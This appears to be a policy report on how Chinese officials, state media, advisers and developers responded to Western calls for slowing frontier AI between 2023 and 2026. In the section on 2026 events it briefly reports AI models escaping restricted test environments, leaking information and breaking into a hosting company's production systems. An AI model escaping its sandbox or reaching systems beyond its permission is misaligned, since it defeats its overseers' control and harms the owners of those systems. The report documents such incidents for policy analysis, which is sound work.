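# How foreign public opinion and calls for restraint affect Chinese AI development and governance

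## Who decides on AI in China, and what would count as a response

The United States and China are the two main builders of frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 researchers, executives and campaigners, many of them in the West, have called for slower development of these models. Dario Amodei, who heads the US developer Anthropic, joined them in September 2026 with an essay in favour of pacing, which means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models without stopping it. He wrote that global pacing would need China's cooperation. The next day President Trump played down such calls, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

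Unilateral restraint means slowing or limiting one's own AI development without a binding promise that rivals will do the same. Much of the argument over it depends on a guess about how China would respond. Restraint looks far more attractive if Chinese developers and regulators would become more cautious too than if they would carry on and close the gap. But "China" here covers a dozen bodies with different powers, and a response from one may not commit the others.

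### The people and bodies that decide

Xi Jinping and the Communist Party leadership set the direction of AI policy and mostly leave the detail to others. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan found little sign that Xi was personally involved in the country's early AI rules. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields but did not do so here, and the rules lacked the uncompromising line typical of his interventions. Xi still sets an outer limit, because no official will write a rule that contradicts his stated wishes. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", as quoted in NDTV's *Explained*. That statement allows every ministry to work on loss of control but does not specify how.

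Just below Xi, two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, handle different parts of AI policy. Cai Qi oversees the internet-control and security apparatus, and Ding Xuexiang oversees economic planning and science. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the officials whom US negotiators would face, suggests that threat assessments from the agencies under Cai probably reach top leaders quickly.

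The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important regulator for AI developers. It drafts the rules on algorithms and generative AI, and its filing system is the main hurdle to releasing a new chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC grew out of the policing of online content, and its head is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. It also guides TC260, the standards committee that writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose recommendations are not legally binding.

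Other ministries hold pieces of the subject:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and coordinates investment. It led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research funding.
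- The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls.
- The Ministry of State Security covers intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security covers cybercrime.

None of these bodies both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has the authority to act across all these fields, so even an official fully convinced by a foreign warning might have no way to act on it. The Asia Society analysts find much the same gap in Washington.

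The Foreign Ministry has rather little say over AI, although it is the part of the government foreigners hear from most. Its spokespeople answer the press and its diplomats attend the talks, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. State media such as the news agency Xinhua and the newspaper *Global Times* don't make decisions about AI, but they are useful evidence of which positions the Party wants or tolerates.

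Academic advisers influence Chinese AI policy without holding government office. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has signed joint statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI. Many of these advisers meet in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its members launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that tests no models itself, and its leading figures have no formal authority to negotiate. Still, Sheehan could often trace provisions in Chinese AI rules back to scholars and think tanks.

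Then there are the developers, who choose what to train, how large to make it and whether to publish it. The best known are:

- DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025;
- Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models;
- Moonshot, which makes Kimi;
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which makes GLM;
- ByteDance and Tencent, whose main businesses are social media and apps.

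Most of China's leading developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers also lobby regulators. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a blander term for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. When the CAC published a very strict draft on generative AI in April 2023, Baidu and other companies quietly pressed for changes, scholars publicly did the same, and the CAC softened the final text. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, say the firms' freedom has since narrowed. Provincial officials reportedly screen DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff have reportedly handed in their passports. A Chinese company that adopts or drops a safety practice may therefore be following a hint from the Party.

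### Foreign signals and Chinese responses

Foreign public sentiment about AI, including fear of it, has no particular author or addressee. Public opinion inside China can change rules, as when an outcry over the conditions of food-delivery workers led to protections for them in the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. Foreign publics don't have that influence over Chinese officials, and their views reach Beijing mostly through news reports, markets and the policies of their own governments.

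Open letters are usually addressed to the signatories' own side. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories asked Washington for help in pacing the AI race, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). The request was not addressed to Chinese officials, though they may have heard about it.

A safety pledge differs from both because the sender must give something up to keep it. Companies from several countries made such pledges at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

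The possible Chinese responses also differ in cost. From cheapest to dearest they run roughly as follows:

- A statement takes a spokesperson a minute. At a press conference on 14 September 2026 somebody asked the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun about Amodei's essay, and he warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".
- A guidance document takes months of committee work and obliges nobody to follow it. On the same day as Guo's remark the standards committee published TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).
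- A binding rule carries legal duties. Since 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce has required companies to register before they export any of 40 listed technologies, advanced AI models among them. The licences and bans that it proposed at the same time are still a draft.
- Company conduct is what developers actually promise and do. In early 2025 sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments that closely resembled the Seoul ones.
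- A slower pace of development would be the dearest response, and it has no clear Chinese example so far. The nearest case dates from 2023, when companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, an episode described in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That delayed release to the public, and nothing suggests that it delayed research or training.

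The order is only rough. A pledge that a company never tests itself against constrains it less than a rule with penalties would, and some Chinese rules, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", are too vague for anyone to enforce. The ranking is still useful because a government that wants to seem cooperative can produce the first two items without changing what any laboratory does. Only the last would achieve what advocates of a Western slowdown hope for. In September 2026, the month of Amodei's essay, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far larger than is now common, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

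### How a foreign signal could work

The least dramatic way foreign opinion can affect Chinese AI governance is through ideas. Sheehan describes Chinese rule-making as a funnel. After something changes in the world, Party ideology defines the problem, scholars, companies and journalists debate solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of these into rules. Foreign ideas enter during the debate. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but had to go ahead without it when it was delayed.

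A more recent sign of foreign influence appears in the Commerce Ministry's draft export rules. One of the draft's tests for a controlled model is whether training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's law SB 53 contain the same figure, and the ministry itself spoke of consulting international practice. This is good evidence that the ministry borrowed the figure, but weak evidence that Chinese officials share the concerns behind it, since the ministry is using it to decide which models may leave the country. The threshold would not slow anyone yet, because the largest Chinese training runs stood at about a fifth of it in October 2026, though the draft's separate test of two trillion parameters does cover a few existing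 models.

Foreign public opinion could also influence Chinese companies through their reputation and sales abroad. Z.ai, for example, sells through Amazon's cloud and has reason to look safe to foreign customers, because it would lose money if the public abroad came to distrust Chinese models. Concern for reputation seems to influence the state less. Sheehan concluded in 2023, partly from conversations with Chinese policy actors, that being a world leader in AI governance was a "nice-to-have" for Beijing and drove few decisions. He noted that regulators had begun with recommendation algorithms, which hardly figured in the global debate. His judgement predates China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, so official interest in looking responsible may have grown.

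A rival's restraint is reciprocation only if one's own restraint caused it. Advocates of going first are relying on this, which is a lot to expect. Beijing would have to notice that American laboratories have slowed, believe that they will stay slow, and then prefer matching them to overtaking them. The Asia Society analysts identify only one concrete understanding on AI between the two governments, the affirmation by Biden and Xi in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the two leaders made it jointly, it is not evidence of whether either would have followed the other.

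Fear of containment, by contrast, gives China a reason to speed up, and an appeal for restraint can add to that fear if readers in Beijing take it as a move to preserve the US lead. Amodei's essay called for a slowdown but also for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put Beijing's question more mildly, asking what cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting access to computing power.

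The same fear can also produce measures that look like caution to outsiders. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson defended the export draft as a way to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk reads most of the draft as protecting Chinese intellectual property and state security. Both motives may well be present, and foreign observers who want to see China as safety-minded, or as purely competitive, can find support in the same text.

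### One event, two reactions

If a Chinese agency publishes something about AI risk a few days after a prominent American calls for restraint, some earlier event may have prompted both, so the timing alone doesn't show that the American influenced the agency. In 2026 there were two obvious candidates for such an event.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with particularly strong cybersecurity skills. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, and had also escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which offered a limited version to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive work.

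The second event came in July. According to a press release from the security firm EC-Council, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face then used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in, because more tightly restricted US models had been less useful. In the West the accident looks like a reason to slow down, but it also gave Chinese developers an argument for publishing their models.

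Chinese officials did react to both events, or at least to the dangers they exposed. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes (*China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). They saw Anthropic's caution about release partly as exclusion. In an article for the CAC's own journal, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Alexander Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, which is close to what had happened to Hugging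 Face. This was eleven days before Amodei published his essay.

TC260's new framework looks like a response to the essay, but the timing is misleading. It appeared two days after the essay, and its preface expresses concern about AI-driven cyberattacks and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. However, Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), places it third in a yearly series, and TC260 released it at the opening of an annual cybersecurity week. The bilingual text runs to some 130 pages, too long for a committee to have drafted in two days. The first edition, published in September 2024, already included a scenario in which AI escapes human control.

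A domestic explanation also has to be ruled out. The Carnegie Endowment analysts see a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen controls when they feel technologically behind and tighten them when they feel strong. By summer 2026 Chinese models had gained noticeably on American ones, so on this account some tightening was due regardless of what foreigners wrote, although the weak economy was a reason to loosen. A Western slowdown might even lead to more Chinese regulation by making China's leaders feel secure, without any of them having accepted the argument for slowing down.

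A Chinese measure that shared a feature with a foreign appeal, but not with the event that prompted the appeal, would be better evidence of influence than timing. For example, Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The Standard reports that China has not proposed this and relies on developer obligations, state-backed standards and outside testing. An explicit citation by Chinese drafters would be stronger evidence, as would a Chinese limit that officials lifted once Western laboratories resumed full-speed development. The absence of a citation is harder to interpret, because an official who took a point from an American executive has little reason to admit it while state media are calling that executive's essay a plan to contain China.

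## How China reacted to open letters and calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

### The pause letter of 2023

Chinese companies first had to respond to a prominent Western call for restraint in spring 2023. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter did not call for export controls or discuss staying ahead of China, so it is a useful comparison with Amodei's 2026 essay, which did both.

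Leading Chinese firms rejected calls to slow down within days. China Daily reported responses from several executives at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. Du Lan of iFlytek, a company best known for speech recognition, opposed a stop or a slowdown and thought that nobody could reverse a technology once it had advanced, but she wanted more work on making AI safe and controllable. Shen Dou of Baidu urged Chinese companies to act as soon as possible and spend less time thinking. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argued on social media that not developing the technology at all was the greatest insecurity. He estimated that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4 and concluded that it was too early for them to worry about the risks.

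Zhou's estimate makes the refusals rather odd. The pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, so a company two years behind GPT-4 had nothing to stop. Chinese firms could have kept catching up for six months while OpenAI paused. If they cared only about their position in the race, they should have welcomed the letter. They may have doubted that OpenAI would stop, or feared that their own regulator would take up the idea of a pause. Boao was also a place to impress investors and officials, and few of them would have wanted to hear caution about the year's most exciting technology.

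The refusals mattered less than they seemed to at the time, because a foreign letter wasn't binding on Chinese companies anyway. Their regulator could make them wait, and it delayed their chatbot releases later that year.

*Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity*, a short opinion column published in the state-owned China Daily on 3 April 2023, backed the letter outright. The columnist wanted somebody to press the "suspension button" for giant AI systems and saw no other way to keep them controllable. An opinion column in an English-language paper isn't government policy, but it shows that a Chinese state outlet could support a Western call for a pause at the time.

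Some researchers and entrepreneurs went further and signed the letter. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes a signatory named Zhang, who disagreed with parts of the letter but hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models. Another, named Cai, thought people had only a couple of years left to prepare because the technology was advancing too fast. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, had a more practical concern, as his university was going to ask students not to use ChatGPT for one semester while it worked out a policy. One of the signatories ran a start-up for internet-connected devices. Such people could sign sincerely without giving up much, since few of them, if any, had a training run to halt.

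### Chinese signatures on later statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University and a former president of Baidu, signed it, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement did not call for a slowdown. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a far more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Zhang also signed this statement, as did Andrew Yao.

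In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and drafted a consensus statement on red lines, or things that AI systems should never do. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) lists among the participants Xue Lan, Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Li Hang, who headed research at ByteDance. Li's participation is interesting because he worked for a company that trains large models, while most of the others were academics and advisers.

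The signatures are decent evidence that some of China's most senior AI scientists fear losing control of the technology, and that the authorities let them say so alongside foreign colleagues. They are much weaker evidence about the pace of Chinese AI development. A scientist who signs a call for a ban on superintelligence doesn't commit Tsinghua or the Politburo to one, and no Chinese developer announced a limit on its training as a result.

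### Replies to the calls of September 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from American laboratory employees, appeared in July 2026. The Chinese replies that made foreign headlines came two months later and targeted three executives, Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk. By then people had begun to confuse the employees' letter with the executives' appeal. On the Trivium China Podcast, produced by a consultancy on Chinese policy, the host Andrew Polk attributed the letter to Amodei. The confusion matters because Amodei attached conditions that directly concerned China, and a Chinese commentator who attacks "the slowdown" may be objecting mainly to those conditions.

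Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, made three proposals. One was for democratic governments to coordinate globally, including with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. He warned that Beijing could gain geopolitical dominance if the United States limited its own capabilities and China did not observe the same limits. He thought a country could slow down only as far as its lead allowed, so to protect that lead he urged tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Altman and Musk backed the slowdown that weekend.

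*Global Times* responded first, with an English-language commentary on Sunday 13 September. According to Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, the commentary conceded that the proposals looked rational but alleged a hidden agenda. It claimed that Washington would first choke off Chinese development to widen the gap, then open conditional talks with Beijing about slowing down. This is a hostile paraphrase of the proposals, but it identifies a real asymmetry. The United States could tighten chip controls immediately and alone, whereas a joint slowdown depended on negotiations. If those failed, China would face the controls without getting a joint slowdown.

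*China Daily* followed on Monday with an editorial, taking the opposite side from its 2023 column. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the newspaper called the three executives' campaign a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It said restrictions on China were shifting to software because curbs on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. It also compared the three firms to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". But the editorial also recommended cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone, and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. Its complaint about exclusion suggests that China may want to take part in such a framework.

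Guo Jiakun made his "fearmongering" remark at the Foreign Ministry on the same day. Forbes BiH notes that he did not comment directly on the proposals to slow down. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at Trivium, nonetheless counts the ministry's reply as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown. Most listeners probably took it that way, but his wording would let Beijing claim later that it had never refused.

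On Tuesday Guo changed his tone and did not repeat the accusation of fearmongering. In a statement on the ministry's website, which ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes, he said that the incredible speed of AI development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own, and that China wanted the United Nations to take the main role.

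Guo's response may have changed overnight for reasons other than a change of mind. The Indian news agency PTI described Tuesday's questions as being about experts' concerns over the dangers of AI, an easier subject for a Chinese spokesman than Amodei's plans for China. Xi's summit with Trump in Washington was nine days away. Guo could also now cite TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released the day before, as proof that China was doing its part. He did not say anything for or against a slower pace on either day.

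By Wednesday *Global Times* was accusing those who opposed a slowdown as well. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, discussed Amodei alongside Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who had said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. The Chinese experts Qi cited thought both positions reflected the same wish to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that those in front want everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade regarded the warnings about runaway AI as a face-saving excuse by companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

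People who regard both racing ahead and slowing down as American containment can't see any American position as good faith, so further appeals won't move them. Ma did make one testable prediction. He said that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going.

September didn't really test whether China would match American restraint, because the United States had no policy of restraint to match. Beijing was replying to three businessmen whose government had already turned them down. Trump rejected the idea of pacing because, as Schaefer sums up his reasoning, America couldn't slow down while China wasn't slowing down.

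### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI that looked likely to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on the technology's risks, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The dialogue can't be a response to the employees' letter or to Amodei, since both came well after it was agreed. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, is a more plausible cause. In an essay published just before the visit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-regarded think tank, cited Mythos as evidence that AI risk had become a global problem.

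The two sides had different ideas of what to discuss. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. Chinese scholars had conditions of their own:

- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocal exchanges, for example on incident reports and methods of testing models. China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, she wrote, and AI security should not become a pretext for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
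- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow topics where both countries clearly share a risk, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation.
- Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons, with more detailed rules and more countries taking part.

These scholars don't speak for the government, though they help shape the debate in China. They proposed testing, communication and red lines, but none of them suggested that either country should develop AI more slowly.

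In May Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they have been slow to appear. One public sign of them came on 20 September, when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade consultations. The Xinhua report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contains only one sentence on AI despite its headline, and gives no topics or results.

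At the Washington summit a few days later, Xi and Trump agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but not on a slowdown. The meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

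The channel is meant to let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. A warning might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one side mistaking a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack, a possibility Xiao had raised in May. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Setting up a hotline also doesn't require either government to slow AI development, so even a working channel would be little evidence that either is willing to do so.

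Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese accounts were less specific. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Foreign Ministry's account describes no particular safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed any global regulation that might stifle AI.

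Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still discussed AI safety with Trump, so chip controls evidently don't stop Beijing from talking about the subject, though limiting its own laboratories would be a much bigger step.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. In early December The Free Press Journal, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Unless officials met quietly, more than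 six months had passed since the announcement without a separate first session. The G20 summit in Miami in December offered another chance, but in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chips.

### The November essays and the Hong Kong panel

On 30 November Amodei and Altman each published another essay, and this time both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman wrote that this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next leading model from November to January 2027, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns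 from a huge body of data. The company wanted the time to protect its model weights better, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. These figures come from a small technology site and deserve some caution.

Amodei also wanted new laws. According to Faisal, these would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may deploy new capabilities, and powers for a US safety body to block unsafe jumps in capability. The Free Press Journal also lists a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

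If the two executives described their companies accurately, Ma Jihua's prediction that nobody would slow down was wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Six weeks is a short delay, and a company that spends it fixing its own security holes is acting partly in its own interest. A sceptic in Beijing would also want better evidence than the companies' own statements.

Chinese experts responded two days later, on 2 December, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. The *South China Morning Post* covered the panel, and other outlets repeated its report. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, was the bluntest speaker. "Development is paramount," he said, and regulators should not hold it back "because of one concern or another". He would restrict only systems that can exceed their original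 design limits or change their own objectives.

Gong Ke, who directs an institute on China's AI development strategies, objected to the people calling for a slowdown. He argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with steady innovation, and he called for mandatory incident reporting.

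Xue Lan, who moderated, was more worried. He warned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. The Turkish site DonanımHaber also reports that he said recursive self-improvement had already begun, and that he preferred stronger monitoring of models to slower development. The English-language reports include his warning but not that preference, so it is unclear how far he agreed with Gao on the pace of development.

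These positions are somewhat closer to Amodei's than the headlines suggested. A regulator must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, so Gong's comparison, taken literally, implies that some models will have to wait. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals overlaps with the worry behind a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, although a system could become much more capable without changing its goals. But Gao clearly opposed slowing AI in general, and his objection, as reported by Faisal and The Free Press Journal, had nothing to do with chips.

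Two days was too short for a laboratory or ministry to change its plans in response to what Anthropic had done, and the panellists control no large commercial laboratory, so the panel should not be treated as a failed test of reciprocation. The panel's views should also be kept separate from the government's. Faisal writes that the Foreign Ministry had dismissed the September proposals as a design to preserve American technological supremacy, but Guo did not say this in the remarks that news agencies quoted. The charge came from *China Daily* and *Global Times*. Attributing it to the ministry makes Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is.

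Reports on the September and December exchanges quote a spokesman, newspapers, trade researchers and academics, but nobody from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. The closest thing to a developer's view is a discussion from January 2026, months before the calls, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In it, Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, asked how China could go faster. He named lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, as a main bottleneck, and wished that more Chinese researchers would take risks on unproven ideas. He said that once others have shown something can be done, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months.

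If Chinese laboratories mostly follow paths that others have proven, as Yao describes, slower progress at the American frontier might slow them too, because they would have less to follow. An outside observer could easily mistake that slowdown for a decision to match American restraint.

### Does China object to the terms or to the idea?

Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. She thinks people who call Beijing dismissive have misread it. She points to the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who discussed some of the gravest risks while indirectly accusing American labs of hypocrisy. If she is right, advocates of pacing could do better in China just by leaving chips and distillation out of their appeals.

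The two *China Daily* pieces partly support her view. In 2023 the newspaper backed a pause that had no anti-Chinese conditions, and in 2026 it attacked a proposed slowdown that had several. Cai Cuihong had already rejected frameworks defined by Washington in May, so Chinese critics did not invent that complaint to dismiss Amodei. Sarah Sun, who founded an AI safety community in Shanghai, presumably wants the warnings to succeed, but she too thinks that talk of keeping the lead makes them look like an excuse for containment. UDN's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* relays her remark from a *New York Times* report.

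But China's position in the race changed along with the terms. In 2023 a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have held back Chinese companies, so a state newspaper could support it without harming them. By September 2026 Qi was citing a Stanford index that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A slowdown at the frontier would now restrict Chinese laboratories as well. *China Daily* may have changed sides because of the chip controls, or because restraint would no longer apply only to Americans. The two pieces are not enough evidence to tell which.

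The companies' answers of 2023 are the best evidence against Schaefer's reading. The proposal that Du, Shen and Zhou rejected contained no export controls, so they were objecting to slowing down itself. But they spoke for companies, while the critics of September 2026 were mostly a ministry and state media. A company may dislike any limit on its products even when the government would accept one in exchange for something it wants. Zhou's reason is also out of date. He thought it was too early to worry because China was two years behind, and few people would say it is that far behind now.

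Some of the resistance comes from how people in China see AI itself, rather than from terms or the race. The *New York Times* found that many people there regard AI as an ordinary technology that can benefit the country with careful planning. Afra Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, asked how anyone could persuade a Party with such powerful control over society to fear an AI running inside a computer. Xi's own call for human control suggests that the leadership does recognise the danger, but it may be more confident than Amodei that the state can deal with it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also argues that China's understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. A Chinese official who warns of AI "getting out of control" may therefore mean something different from an American researcher who uses the same phrase.

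The claim that China accepts the idea but rejects the terms is about half right. Chinese officials readily say that AI could escape human control, but neither Guo in September nor Xi in November endorsed a slowdown in improving the most capable models on any terms. It remains unproven that China accepts a slowdown in principle, because nobody who could deliver American restraint has offered Beijing one without the chip controls.

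Public statements can't settle how Beijing would respond to such an offer, and Guo's answer of 14 September is little evidence either way. A leadership that had decided never to slow down would have been content with that answer, but so would one that was privately willing to slow down in return for relief from chip controls. The second would hardly have shown enthusiasm nine or ten days before a summit, since that would have given away a concession before the bargaining started.

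Silence is also hard to interpret. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". Engineers at a Chinese laboratory who wanted a slower pace would be unwise to publish an open letter like the one from OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff, so the lack of such a letter is weak evidence that they are content with the pace. This control also means that foreigners hear mostly from people whose views the Party tolerates.

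Statements can still be informative when they carry some risk for the speaker or address a domestic audience. Chen Yixin's article in the CAC's journal was mainly for Chinese officials, so he had less reason to try to appear responsible to foreigners. Yao and Zhang signed a call to ban superintelligence while China's leaders were promoting AI as a source of growth. These cases suggest that concern about advanced AI in China is more than diplomatic politeness, though neither shows that the state is willing to slow AI development.

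A major security incident is the one thing Schaefer can imagine changing Beijing's policy on open-weight releases. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects that officials would then restrict releases without telling outsiders what had happened. Foreigners might therefore see China restrict its most capable models without knowing that an accident there had prompted it.

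## How Western warnings and public opinion are reported in China

The state-media attacks on Amodei that made news abroad in September 2026 came from English-language papers. People in China who follow AI can also learn about Western worries from WeChat technology accounts, financial news sites and the question-and-answer forum Zhihu. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined how such outlets covered four Western essays on advanced AI. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who reads Chinese, did the research as a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. AI Frontiers published it in May 2026, four months before Amodei's essay on pacing.

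### The four essays in Chinese

Duff collected 61 sources from mainland China that discussed one of these essays:

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping the US dominant through an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states may deter each other from developing superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
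| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
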